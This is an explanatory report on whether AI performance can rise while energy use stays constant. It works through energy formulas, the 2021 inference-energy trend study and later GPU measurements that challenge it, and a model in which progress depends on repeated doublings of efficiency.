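# Whether AI performance can keep rising at constant energy use

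## What it means to hold the energy of AI constant

The energy use of artificial intelligence (AI) is the electricity that data centres use to create and run AI models. Larger models have generally performed better but needed more computation, which raises the question of whether performance can keep rising while electricity use stays constant. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) concluded that it can. Whether that is right depends partly on which energy use is held constant. It could be the electricity used for one answer, for training one model or for all AI worldwide, and one of these can stay constant while another triples.

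The models in this report are neural networks, programs that turn an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. They multiply by numbers called parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. During training, the computer runs text through the network, compares each prediction with the text that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running the trained model to get an answer. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For OpenAI's models, a token averages about 0.75 of a word, according to Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use*.

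The unit of computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one multiplication or addition of two numbers with fractional parts. Compute is the total number of these operations that a training run or an answer takes. Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOPS with a capital S, for operations per second, which is a measure of speed.

### Energy and power

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which a machine uses it. The joule is the basic unit of energy. A device that draws one watt uses one joule every second, and in an hour it uses one watt-hour, or 3,600 joules. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Measuring electricity* gives the example of a 40-watt bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours.

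The same conversion works for whole industries. *Position* (2026), a paper on inference as the production of tokens from electricity, divides the International Energy Agency's estimate of 415 terawatt-hours for data centres of all kinds in 2024 by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives an average draw of about 47 gigawatts. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, a database of published energy estimates, offers a rule of thumb for personal use: if a billion people each use 24 watt-hours a day, the average draw is one gigawatt, about the output of a large power reactor. Constant energy per year therefore means constant average power, although the draw at any given hour may be well above the average.

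### The energy formula

Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, split the electricity of a model into the energy of training plus the number of queries times the energy of each. The second part breaks down further:

**total energy = training energy + (number of uses × tokens per use × FLOPs per token ÷ operations per joule × data-centre overhead)**

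The *number of uses* is how many times anyone runs the model in the period, including runs that no user sees. An assistant that searches the web or edits a program may call its model many times for one typed request. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) simulated AI use at Australian universities and found that multiplying a typical energy figure by the number of visible prompts missed 70 to 93% of the yearly electricity in the model. Hidden calls account for part of the gap. The rest comes from a few very heavy requests, which raise the mean far above the median, and the formula needs the mean. These results come from a simulation, not meter readings, but the need to use the mean follows from arithmetic.

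*Tokens per use* counts the tokens the model reads and writes, including any intermediate reasoning the user never sees. It can rise sharply while the model stays the same size. *How much energy does your AI prompt use?*, in Science News, reports Dauner and Socher's tests of 14 open models, in which those that reason step by step used an average of 543.5 tokens per question, roughly fourteen times the 37.7 used by the others.

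*FLOPs per token* depends mainly on the size of the model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. In a mixture of experts, a network divided into parts of which only a few work on each token, only the active parameters count. The estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. This work adds little for short exchanges, but by the paper's formula, a network that represents each token internally by 10,000 numbers uses as many FLOPs on it as on everything else once the text reaches 120,000 tokens.

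*Operations per joule* is the hardware efficiency. Desislavov and colleagues calculate it by dividing a chip's operations per second by its power in joules per second. They use the manufacturer's peak speed and maximum power, which *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025) treats as an idealised best case. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. *Position* collects figures for models of about 65 billion parameters that show how much this efficiency can change by itself. One setup needed about 3.5 joules per token, which works out at 37 billion operations per joule. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 reduced the energy to about 1.2 joules per token, or 108 billion operations per joule. The two measurements come from different studies, so the ratio is rough, but the number of operations per token is the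 same in both.

*Data-centre overhead* is the energy used for cooling and power conversion. Engineers measure it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering the building divided by the electricity reaching the computers, so an overhead of 50% gives a PUE of 1.5. *Position* puts the industry average at about 1.56 and the best sites at 1.08 to 1.09. Moving a model from an average site to one of the best saves about 30% of its energy. A saving that large can't be repeated, because PUE can't fall below 1.

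The last two factors can miss some electricity. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports the energy used by prompts to Google's Gemini assistant. Its total includes the ordinary processors and memory beside the AI chips, and machines that stand idle in case of a surge. The working AI chips used only 58% of that total, by Bahi's calculation from the paper's figures. The formula accounts for the rest if "operations per joule" refers to the whole fleet of servers, but it underestimates energy use if that term is a chip's rated efficiency.

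*Training energy* can be calculated in the same way. Patterson and colleagues compute it as hours of training × number of processors × average power per processor × PUE. Another method starts from the size of the model and its training data. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, 2 to make the prediction and 4 to work out how to correct the parameters. Dividing the total FLOPs by operations per joule and multiplying by the overhead gives the energy. That covers only the final run. A full account of training must also include experiments, dead ends and models that are never released, for which companies use many times as much compute, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The formula still leaves out the energy used to manufacture the chips and run users' own devices.

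### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, so that each token takes 200 billion FLOPs. If an average use involves 1,500 tokens, it takes 300 trillion FLOPs. At 200 billion operations per joule, the servers need 1,500 joules per use, and multiplying by 1.2 for overhead gives 1,800 joules, or half a watt-hour. With 400 billion uses a year, a little over a billion a day, inference takes 200 gigawatt-hours a year.

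Suppose also that the company trained the model on 10 trillion tokens. Training would take 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴, FLOPs, and use 10 gigawatt-hours at the same efficiency and overhead. Ten thousand processors drawing a kilowatt each would finish in about 35 days. The total for the year is 210 gigawatt-hours, an average draw of about 24 megawatts.

In the second year the company replaces its chips with new ones that do twice as many operations per joule, and trains a model with twice as many active parameters on the same amount of text. People use the better model three times as often.

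| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of uses | 400 billion | 1,200 billion |
| Tokens per use | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| FLOPs per token | 200 billion | 400 billion |
| Operations per joule | 200 billion | 400 billion |
| Data-centre overhead | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Energy per answer | 0.5 Wh | 0.5 Wh |
| Energy of the training run | 10 GWh | 10 GWh |
| Total energy | 210 GWh | 610 GWh |

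### The break-even rule

Because the inference part of the formula is a product, what matters is the factor by which each term grows from one year to the next. Inference energy stays constant only if

**growth in uses × growth in tokens per use × growth in FLOPs per token × growth in overhead ÷ growth in operations per joule = 1**

For total energy to stay constant as well, training energy must not grow. In the example, the product is 3 × 1 × 2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 3, so inference energy triples. With three times the uses and chips twice as efficient, the company would have had to cut FLOPs per token to two thirds of the first year's level to keep inference energy constant. That means building a model with about 67 billion active parameters instead of 200 billion. Any gain in performance would then have to come from something other than size.

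Holding total energy constant allows a fall in either training or serving energy to offset a rise in the other. Patterson and colleagues consider a model that uses 10% of its energy for training and 90% for serving users. A successor that takes twice as much energy to train but a fifth less to serve would use 20 + 72 = 92 units where the old one used 100. But where training is a small share of the total, even eliminating it would offset only a small growth in use.

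### Three versions of the question

"Constant energy" can mean constant energy per answer. This is the meaning closest to what Desislavov and colleagues calculated, which was the joules needed to pass one image or one short text through a network once. This measure excludes the number of uses, and they state that their conclusion assumes this number is constant. If one answer takes several passes, as when a language model writes one token after another, energy per pass and energy per answer can also diverge.

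Constant energy can refer to the energy used by a single training run. In the invented example, this stays at 10 gigawatt-hours because compute and efficiency both double. It would have doubled if the company had also doubled the training text to match the larger model. Even if the energy per run stays constant, the total energy used for training can rise if more companies train models and the number of runs grows.

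Holding energy constant can also refer to all AI together, which means adding up the formula over every model that anyone trains or runs. Only with this version can a grid operator estimate how many power stations to expect. In the table, an answer uses half a watt-hour and a training run uses 10 gigawatt-hours in both years, yet the total nearly triples. Conversely, if the energy per answer doubles and people ask for half as many answers, the total energy used for inference stays the same.

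Under all of these versions, compute can still grow if efficiency improves. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes the relation as power × time = compute ÷ efficiency, so when energy is fixed, compute grows exactly as fast as efficiency. In the example, a company that held inference to 200 gigawatt-hours in the second year could still perform twice as many operations as in the first. It could use them to serve twice as many uses, give answers twice as long or run a model twice the size, but it could not do all three at once. Only longer answers or a larger model could make an answer better.

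### Scaling laws and algorithmic efficiency

Scaling laws are formulas that describe how much a model improves with more compute. Researchers fit them to the results of many training runs and measure performance by the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted the form L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L₀ is a floor that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the excess loss due to the model's limited size and limited training. Both shrink as N and D grow, but each doubling removes less than the one before. A company with better chips and a fixed energy budget can therefore expect a lower loss, but with diminishing gains. *From Approximation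 to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends treating the curve as a local empirical model, since its slope can differ between experimental regimes. A given fall in loss also does not produce a fixed gain on the tasks people care about.

Better methods also make compute more effective. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, define this progress as the reduction over time in the compute needed to reach a past level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives this definition alongside a second one, more capability from the same training compute. As an example of the second, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla performed better on a wide range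 of tests, and by the rule of 2 FLOPs per parameter, it also takes a quarter of the operations per token whenever it is used. Such gains multiply with hardware gains, but their size may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes the gain as a function f(C), where the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old one achieved with C. If f is constant, small and large laboratories save the same proportion of compute, but if f rises with C, the gain is scale-dependent and someone who holds compute down gets less of it.

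## The view that performance can rise at constant energy

By 2021, several studies had found that neural networks were growing exponentially. Researchers at OpenAI estimated that the compute AI models used had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which suggested that energy use might be rising about as fast. To check this, Desislavov and colleagues in 2021 studied inference, the running of a finished model, because most earlier work was about training. A company trains a model once but may run it millions of times. The study cites an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of costs, though the source is an online talk by Amazon Web Services. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024), which later tested the 2021 method, cites lower shares from two companies. Inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021,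 and 70% of the power capacity of Meta's AI systems.

The 2021 paper also differs from earlier work in the models it compares. A model that sets a new record usually takes a lot of energy to run, and over the next year or two researchers find ways to get similar results with less. Desislavov and colleagues call the record-setters "cutting-edge" models. They call the more efficient successors "general-use" models because companies tend to adopt them. A study that follows only cutting-edge models will therefore overestimate how fast the energy use of everyday AI is growing.

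### Estimating joules from FLOPs

For images, they used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model assigns each of 50,000 test photographs to one of 1,000 categories, and its accuracy is the share it gets right with its first guess. They chose models by accuracy and number of citations, and Yang and colleagues count 94 of them. For each model, they recorded the FLOPs of a forward pass, which is one run of an image through the network.

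Some of these figures needed adjusting. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, originally averaged ten predictions from different parts of each photograph. The researchers used its accuracy with a single prediction because the published FLOPs cover only one pass. Where no FLOPs figure existed, they estimated one. For example, EfficientNet-L2 is 1.71 times as deep and 2.15 times as wide as a smaller network that takes 74 billion FLOPs, and it processes images at 1.33 times the resolution. FLOPs in this family grow with depth and with the squares of width and resolution, so the estimate is 74 × 1.71 × 2.15² × 1.33², or about 1,040 billion.

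For language, they used GLUE, a set of nine tests of sentence understanding, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. A model gives its whole answer in one pass over the text, unlike a chatbot. They found compute estimates for 19 language models released since 2017, but GLUE scores for only 11 of them. The largest model with a score had 335 million parameters, while GPT-3, which had no score, has 175 billion. Their comparison of performance with energy in language therefore covers only models that were small even by 2021 standards.

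For hardware efficiency, Desislavov and colleagues collected the rated speed and maximum power of graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia released between 2010 and 2021. GPUs are the chips that run most neural networks. The rated speeds of newer GPUs are hard to reach in practice because they include tensor cores, circuits that do low-precision multiplication very quickly but can't do every operation a network needs. The researchers corrected for this with published benchmarks of how much faster real models ran with tensor cores switched on. For the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020, the correction cut the assumed efficiency on image models from 780 to 131 GFLOPs per joule, where a GFLOP is a billion FLOPs. The corrected figure is still 20 times the 6.5 GFLOPs per joule of the oldest card in the data, from 2010.

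Finally, they fitted a trend line to the chips' efficiency and divided each model's FLOPs by the trend's efficiency at its release date. Their estimates therefore assume that each model runs on hardware from the year it was released. This is the right comparison for a question about total energy over time, but it combines progress in models with progress in chips.

### What they found

Their clearest evidence is a list of models that need about as many FLOPs as AlexNet. The table below gives most of them, with a larger model for comparison.

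| Model | Year | ImageNet accuracy | GFLOPs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 56.5% | 1.42 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 70.6% | 1.14 |
| MobileNetV2 1.4 | 2018 | 74.7% | 1.18 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 2019 | 79.1% | 1.40 |
| NoisyStudent-B1 | 2019 | 81.5% | 1.40 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 2021 | 90.2% | 1,040 |

In seven years, accuracy rose by 25 points with no increase in compute per image. Energy per image also fell because chips improved. On a 2012 graphics card rated at 15.85 GFLOPs per joule, AlexNet needs about 0.09 joules per image. EfficientNet-B1 on a V100, a data-centre GPU from 2018, needs about 0.012 joules at the corrected efficiency, less than a seventh as much. Both figures are approximate because they use individual chips from the paper's data instead of its trend line.

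The last nine points of accuracy took far more compute. EfficientNet-L2 needs over 700 times the FLOPs of NoisyStudent-B1. ViT-G/14, a still larger model in the same data, reached 90.45% with 5,270 GFLOPs, gaining another quarter of a point over EfficientNet-L2 with five times the compute.

In the same data, later models match the accuracy of earlier ones with much less computation. In February 2018, an image-recognition network called AmoebaNet-A reached 83.9% accuracy with 208 GFLOPs per image. By May 2019, EfficientNet-B6 had reached 84.0% with 38 GFLOPs, and six months later NoisyStudent-B3 reached 84.1% with 3.6, a 58-fold reduction from AmoebaNet-A in 21 months. Language models also improved in this way. GPT-1 scored 75.1 on GLUE in 2018 with 30 GFLOPs for a text of 128 tokens, and less than two years later a small version of MobileBERT scored 75.8 with 3.1.

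Part of the gain in image classification came from extra training data. The NoisyStudent models were trained on 300 million images in addition to ImageNet, while EfficientNet-B1 used ImageNet alone. More training data doesn't change the FLOPs of a forward pass, so in a study of inference the improvement from 79.1% to 81.5% appears to need no extra compute. The extra compute is used in training, which the paper leaves out.

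### The two trend lines

Desislavov and colleagues summarised the results with two lines on a graph of energy against time. The energy axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. For image models, one line follows each year's most accurate model and the other follows all models.

The line for the most accurate models rises steeply, although better chips reduce the slope. By the same method as above, EfficientNet-L2 would use about 8 joules per image on an A100, which is about 90 times AlexNet's energy for 730 times the FLOPs. The line for all models is almost horizontal, but Desislavov and colleagues say that a slight slope on such a graph can still mean slow exponential growth, and that a few extreme models influence the fit.

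In language, the two lines are further apart. The upper line follows the models that needed the most compute when they were released. FLOPs per token grew more than 3,000-fold between the original Transformer in June 2017 and GPT-3 in May 2020. The study found that the energy use of ordinary language models may even have fallen over the same period.

The nearly flat line is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers more than general-use models, including the record-setters and very compact networks designed for phones. If researchers had begun to publish more compact networks, the line would have flattened without any model getting better. The paper also has no figures on which models companies were running, and uses citations to measure popularity. A change in the mix of models wouldn't affect the comparisons at equal accuracy, so they support the claim about general-use models better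 than the trend line does.

They compared AI's energy use with people's. A human body uses about 100 joules a second, on a diet of 2,000 kilocalories a day. An average American uses about 10,000 joules a second, including transport and heating. One pass of the best image models was approaching 100 joules. They concluded that even if everyone used one pass every second, AI would use less energy per person than the body does.

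For the world as a whole, that could still be a lot of electricity. Eight billion people each using 8 joules a second would draw 64 gigawatts, more than the 47 gigawatts that all the world's data centres averaged in 2024. If they used EfficientNet-B1 instead, at 0.012 joules a second each, they would draw about a tenth of a gigawatt. The paper's conclusion depends heavily on whether people use a cutting-edge or a general-use model, because the energy use of the two differs by a factor of several hundred.

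### The conclusion and its limit

Desislavov and colleagues concluded that if AI's energy use stayed constant, "the improvement in performance could be sustained with algorithmic improvements" and a fast increase in the number of parameters. The mention of parameters is surprising because, in their own data, models with more parameters generally need more FLOPs.

This conclusion is more confident than the paper's analysis. In the analysis, rising efficiency does not cancel out rising compute for cutting-edge models, and whether it does for general-use models is "less clear". The discussion then describes general-use models as improving steadily at almost constant energy, and the main conclusion extends this to AI as a whole. The data can support the narrower claim that a user content to stay a year or two behind the best models could have had better performance each year without using more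 energy per image or short text. The paper does not examine whether low-energy models would have kept appearing if nobody had built the high-energy ones first.

The only condition they state is that the number of uses stays constant. They compare AI with cars, which became more efficient over two decades while the number on the road grew. They consider it very difficult to estimate how many passes each person already uses, and leave that for later research.

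Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023) published a revised version of the preprint in a journal as *Trends in AI inference energy consumption: Beyond the performance-vs-parameter laws of deep learning*. The new subtitle puts more emphasis on the contrast with studies of model size. The abstract differs from the preprint's by only one verb, "analyse" instead of "study", and its only caveat is still the number of uses. The sentence quoted above comes from the preprint.

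### Measurements of 1,200 models

Desislavov and colleagues did not measure energy, and they acknowledged that a precise analysis would require running each network on its original hardware and software. Yang and colleagues did much of that work, but only on recent hardware. They ran 1,200 ImageNet models from a public library on two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and its successor, the H100. They tested each model with both PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and TensorRT, Nvidia's software for speeding up trained models.

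The energy per image depends on how many images the GPU processes together, because a small batch leaves much of the chip idle. For each model, the researchers started with one image at a time and doubled the batch until the GPU's memory was full. Each measurement lasted more than 10 seconds, and they read the chip's power sensor 100 times a second. The results cover only the GPU, not the rest of the server or the cooling.

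They also repeated the 2021 paper's FLOP-based calculation and compared it with their measurements on the A100. The calculation gave about a third of the measured energy on average, and for some models it was too low by a factor of nearly 40.

Most of the error must come from speed. The method assumes that a chip runs at its maximum power and its rated speed. The power assumption was about right, since all the models drew about the maximum power at their most efficient batch sizes. So if the energy estimate is three times too low, the chip must have taken three times as long as its rated speed implies. In the worst cases, it did useful calculations at less than 3% of that speed.

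The factor of three comes from a test of the general FLOP-based method. It may not apply exactly to the 2021 figures, because Yang and colleagues do not mention the correction for tensor cores.

### When the error changes the trend

If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the claim about trends would still hold. Multiplying all the energies by three, for example, moves both lines up a logarithmic graph by the same distance and leaves their slopes unchanged. The energy use of general-use models would still be almost constant, but three times higher than estimated.

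The comparison with the human body is less reliable because it depends on the absolute amount of energy used. By the FLOP-based method, ViT-G/14 would use about 40 joules per image on an A100. If the actual figure were three times that, it would be about 120 joules, more than the body uses in a second.

The error averages a factor of three and in some cases reaches nearly 40, so it clearly varies between models. Its effect on the trend depends on whether it is larger for newer models than for older ones. Yang and colleagues give the error as a single distribution, not broken down by architecture or year, but the benchmarks that Desislavov and colleagues used to correct for tensor cores allow a rough check. These benchmarks include the number of images per second that a V100 processed with several networks. Multiplying that number by the FLOPs per image gives the speed the chip actually reached,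 and dividing the chip's 300-watt maximum power by the images per second gives the energy per image.

| Model on a V100, without tensor cores | Year | GFLOPs per image | Images per second | Share of rated speed | Joules per image at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 7.6 | 1,261 | 61% | 0.24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 0.78 | 2,968 | 15% | 0.10 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 2019 | 8.4 | 376 | 20% | 0.80 |

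EfficientNet-B4 needs only a tenth more FLOPs than ResNet-50 but over three times the energy. EfficientNet-B0 needs about a tenth of ResNet-50's FLOPs but over 40% of its energy. The FLOP-based method therefore understates the energy use of both newer networks relative to ResNet-50, and much of the paper's evidence that general-use models came to need little energy comes from the EfficientNet family. Three networks on one chip are too few to establish how large this effect is across all 94, but they suggest that the nearly flat line should slope upwards more steeply.

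The comparison with AlexNet better supports the claim that performance can rise at constant energy, though it does not show that energy per image fell sharply. With tensor cores on, the V100 processed 6,176 images a second with EfficientNet-B0, or about 16 GFLOPs per joule. At the same efficiency, EfficientNet-B1 would need about 0.09 joules per image, over seven times the FLOP-based estimate. That eliminates the saving, but it is no more than the estimate for AlexNet on its 2012 card, which is itself a best case because it assumes the card reached its full rated speed. Accuracy still rose from 56.5% to 79.1% without any increase in energy per image.

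Desislavov and colleagues knew that FLOPs could be a misleading guide to energy use. They cite earlier measurements by Henderson and colleagues, who found that energy follows FLOPs closely within one type of network and less closely across types. They argue that this scatter matters less in a trend over many years on a logarithmic scale. That is a good reply if the errors are random, but not if FLOPs misestimate energy in the same direction for a whole family of newer networks.

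Other studies disagree on how well FLOPs predict energy. *Energy Variation in Training Modern Computer Vision Architectures* (2026), a study of training, hypothesizes that the two are strongly related but that networks with similar FLOPs can differ substantially in energy use, depending on how efficiently the hardware handles their main operations. It cites large-scale analyses in which neither FLOPs nor parameter counts always predicted energy reliably. In *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (2025), a study of image generators, FLOP-based predictions carried over from one type of network to another and between two GPU models. Yang and colleagues themselves found a correlation of 0.87 between FLOPs and measured energy, which is strong but still allows large errors for individual models.

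Software can shift the trend the other way. Switching from PyTorch to TensorRT cut the energy use of the same models on the same A100 by a factor of 3.9 on average, and by up to ten for some. A method that bases efficiency on the chip can't capture most of these gains. If companies run newer models with better software, the 2021 estimates miss some of the progress. The true slope for general-use models could be higher or lower than estimated, and nobody has measured it with each year's hardware and software.

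### Smaller gains at higher energy

The measurements also show that each tenfold increase in energy improved accuracy less than the one before. The most energy-hungry model used about 10,000 times as much energy per image as the least. The first tenfold increase raised accuracy from 40% to 80%, the second to about 87% and the third to about 90%, while the last added almost nothing. The first three increases cut the error rate by factors of about 3, 1.5 and 1.3, so the shrinking gains aren't just a result of accuracy being capped at 100%. *The Hidden Joules* (Yang and Armour, 2025), the conference version of the study, reports the same steep decline.

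Yang and colleagues extended their fitted curve to perfect accuracy and got 207 megawatt-hours for a single image. No perfectly accurate model exists, and the figure is far outside the range of the data, but it gives an idea of how flat the curve becomes.

Giving up the last three points of accuracy saves about nine tenths of the energy, which helps anyone trying to hold energy constant. But efficiency gains add less and less accuracy when they go into larger models. If a chip performs ten times as many operations per joule, a company can run a model with ten times the FLOPs at the same energy. Near the top of the range, that would add three points of accuracy or fewer. To improve by more than that at constant energy, researchers would need better designs or training methods, which raise the accuracy reached with any given number of FLOPs.

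To look for this kind of progress, Yang and colleagues grouped the models by year of publication and ran them all on the same chips, so the differences between years come only from the models. Among models that use a lot of energy, accuracy at a given energy use rose consistently from year to year. Among the least accurate models, the energy needed for a given accuracy fell, though less regularly. Progress was weakest between these two groups, towards models that combine high accuracy with low energy use.

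If the 2021 conclusion is right, general-use models should be improving in the middle of the range. The weak progress there does not refute it, because Desislavov and colleagues counted better chips as well as better models, and a test on fixed hardware leaves out gains from chips. ImageNet was also an old benchmark by the time of the later models, so researchers may have put less effort into solving it efficiently. But if models in the middle of the range improve slowly on a given chip, most of the improvement at constant energy has to come from better chips.

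## The view that progress lasts while efficiency keeps doubling

If AI's energy use stays constant, a better model has to come from using the same energy more efficiently. In *The Race to Efficiency*, Chien-Ping Lu (2025) calculated how much progress a given rate of improvement allows by combining a scaling law with a yearly rate at which efficiency doubles. In a revised version of the model from March 2026, Lu concludes that AI can keep improving only if efficiency keeps doubling. The precedent is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Lu treats it as a target that the chip industry organised itself around rather than a law of nature.

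### What a scaling law counts

A scaling law relates a model's loss to its training compute, regardless of the hardware used. Suppose two companies train the same network on the same text, one on old chips with 16-bit numbers and the other on new chips with 8-bit numbers. If the 8-bit training works well, both models end up with about the same loss, although the company with old chips has used several times as much electricity. Both runs have the same *logical compute*, Lu's term for the number of operations needed to train a standard version of the network, with every parameter active for each token and every number in the same format.

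The electricity bill depends on how much logical compute a company gets from each joule. Lu divides this efficiency into four factors: the chips and their memory, the number format, the network architecture, and the software that keeps the chips busy. A mixture of experts that matches a standard network's performance with a quarter of the operations counts as a fourfold gain in the architecture factor. Lu's definition of efficiency therefore includes gains from better methods as well as hardware efficiency.

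The efficiency gains from each factor multiply, so their doubling rates add. If chips and methods each double efficiency every two years, together they double it every year. Lu calls the division into factors approximate because the factors affect one another. For example, a more compact number format saves little on chips that have no circuits for it.

### From parameters and data to compute

Lu starts from the law of Hoffmann and colleagues for N parameters and D training tokens. With E for the floor, and a and b for the two exponents, it reads

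**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

Training takes about C = 6ND FLOPs, so with a fixed amount of compute, a company that doubles the parameters must halve the text. To find the best balance between the two, substitute D = C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. The result is that

**N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D grows as C^(a/(a+b))**

With these values, A/N^a and B/D^b both shrink as the same power of compute, so they combine into a single term:

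**L(C) = E + K·C^(−κ), where κ = ab/(a+b)**

If a and b are equal, parameters and text each grow as the square root of compute, and κ is half of either exponent. κ is smaller than a and b because extra compute must support both a larger model and more text.

Lu's 2026 curves use κ = 0.063. With that value, doubling the compute cuts the excess loss by about 4%. Halving the excess loss takes about 60,000 times the compute and, at constant efficiency, about 60,000 times the energy.

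### Adding a rate of improvement

Lu then assumes that average power stays constant while efficiency doubles β times a year, so that after t years efficiency is 2^(βt) times its starting value. The 2025 version illustrates average power with Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 16,000 GPUs. Training might draw 16 megawatts for a few months, but the same energy spread over a year averages about 3.5 megawatts.

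Let C₀ be the compute that one year's energy provides at the start. Each later year provides more, and the total after t further years is

**C(t) = C₀ × (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))**

The fraction is the sum of a growing exponential. When β is zero, it becomes simply t, so ten more years on the same machines bring the total to 11 times C₀. Putting this total into the scaling law gives the excess loss as a share of its starting value:

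**X(t) = (1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2))^(−κ)**

In 2025 Lu used a smaller exponent, 0.048, and applied it to the whole loss, with no floor. Cutting the loss to 0.68 of its starting value would then take about 3,000 times the compute, or about 3,000 years on the same machines. It would take about 20 years if efficiency doubled every two years, and about six years if efficiency doubled every six months. Lu therefore suggested that strong progress within a decade may need a doubling every six months or faster.

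Lu (2026) uses excess loss, which is the loss above the floor. This makes more sense than using total loss because no amount of compute can remove the floor. But an exponent fitted to total loss is too small for excess loss. If the floor is half of the total, a 5% fall in total loss is a 10% fall in excess loss. The model's results are therefore sensitive to whether researchers fitted the exponent κ to total or excess loss.

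### Ten years at constant energy

The table uses κ = 0.063 over ten years. Lu's baseline is 0.5 efficiency doublings a year, similar to Moore's law, and 0.75 is a historical rate for image-recognition methods.

| Efficiency doublings per year (β) | Excess loss if all energy since the start goes into one model | Excess loss if each training run gets the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
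| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The middle column follows Lu's formula. At 0.5 doublings a year, efficiency grows 32-fold in ten years and the accumulated compute reaches about 90 times C₀, which gives 90^(−0.063), or 0.75. In the right-hand column, a company trains a new model in year ten with the same energy it used for the first one. That run gets 32 times the compute, and its excess loss is 32^(−0.063), or 0.80. The general formula for training runs that use equal energy is 2^(−κβt).

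The right-hand column answers the question of constant energy more directly. The middle column holds power constant, but the total energy put into the model grows, reaching 11 years of electricity by year ten. This is why the loss in that column falls even when efficiency never improves. Lu intends the formula to describe a series of projects that build on one another, and companies do reuse parts of old models. But they usually start major models from scratch, so most of the energy that went into the old model doesn't contribute to the new one. If each run uses the same energy and efficiency doesn't improve, the new model is no better than the old.

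The two columns move closer together as β rises because recent years then make up more of the total. At 0.75 doublings a year, the tenth year alone supplies about 40% of the accumulated compute.

How far excess loss falls depends heavily on κ. With κ at 0.063, it falls over ten years by 20% for a 32-fold gain in efficiency and by 28% for a 180-fold gain, which may look small. If κ were 0.126, excess loss at 0.5 doublings a year would fall to 0.65 of its starting value instead of 0.80.

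Lu's model covers only training, but more efficient chips also reduce the energy needed to run an AI model. If the exponents a and b are equal, a model trained with 32 times the compute has between five and six times the parameters. On chips that are 32 times as efficient, each token would take less than a fifth as much energy as before. The company could serve more than five times as many tokens without using more electricity.

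None of these figures measures ability, so an excess loss of 0.80 does not mean that the model is 20% or 25% better at anything. Loss is an average over every token, including the many that are easy to guess, so a small change can hide a large improvement on the few tokens that decide whether a proof or a program works. After a model has learned to predict text, companies also train it further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematical problems. This can greatly improve its answers without lowering the loss that the scaling law describes. Lu limits the main argument to the first stage of training and notes that researchers have not agreed on a similar law for later stages.

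### How fast methods have improved

Lu estimates β from past data by converting the factor by which efficiency improved into doublings and dividing by the number of years. For instance, the price of answers at the level of GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold over two years, which gives 4.1 doublings a year. But prices also reflect competition and profit margins, so they are a poor guide to energy. Studies that count training compute are closer to the quantity used in Lu's model.

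Hernandez and Brown counted the FLOPs needed to train different image networks to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times fewer, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half the FLOPs. However, AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and counting only those 62 reduces the gain to 30-fold.

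Estimates of progress in methods also depend on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes this progress look small, because old networks can reach it with a little more compute. With a hard target, better methods appear to explain almost all of the improvement, because an old network might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach it.

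*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published evaluations from 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), which is about 1.5 doublings of efficiency a year. At that rate, the formula for equal training runs gives an excess loss of 0.52 after ten years. This assumes that the gain doesn't depend on growing compute, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the scale-independent part at only about 9% a year.

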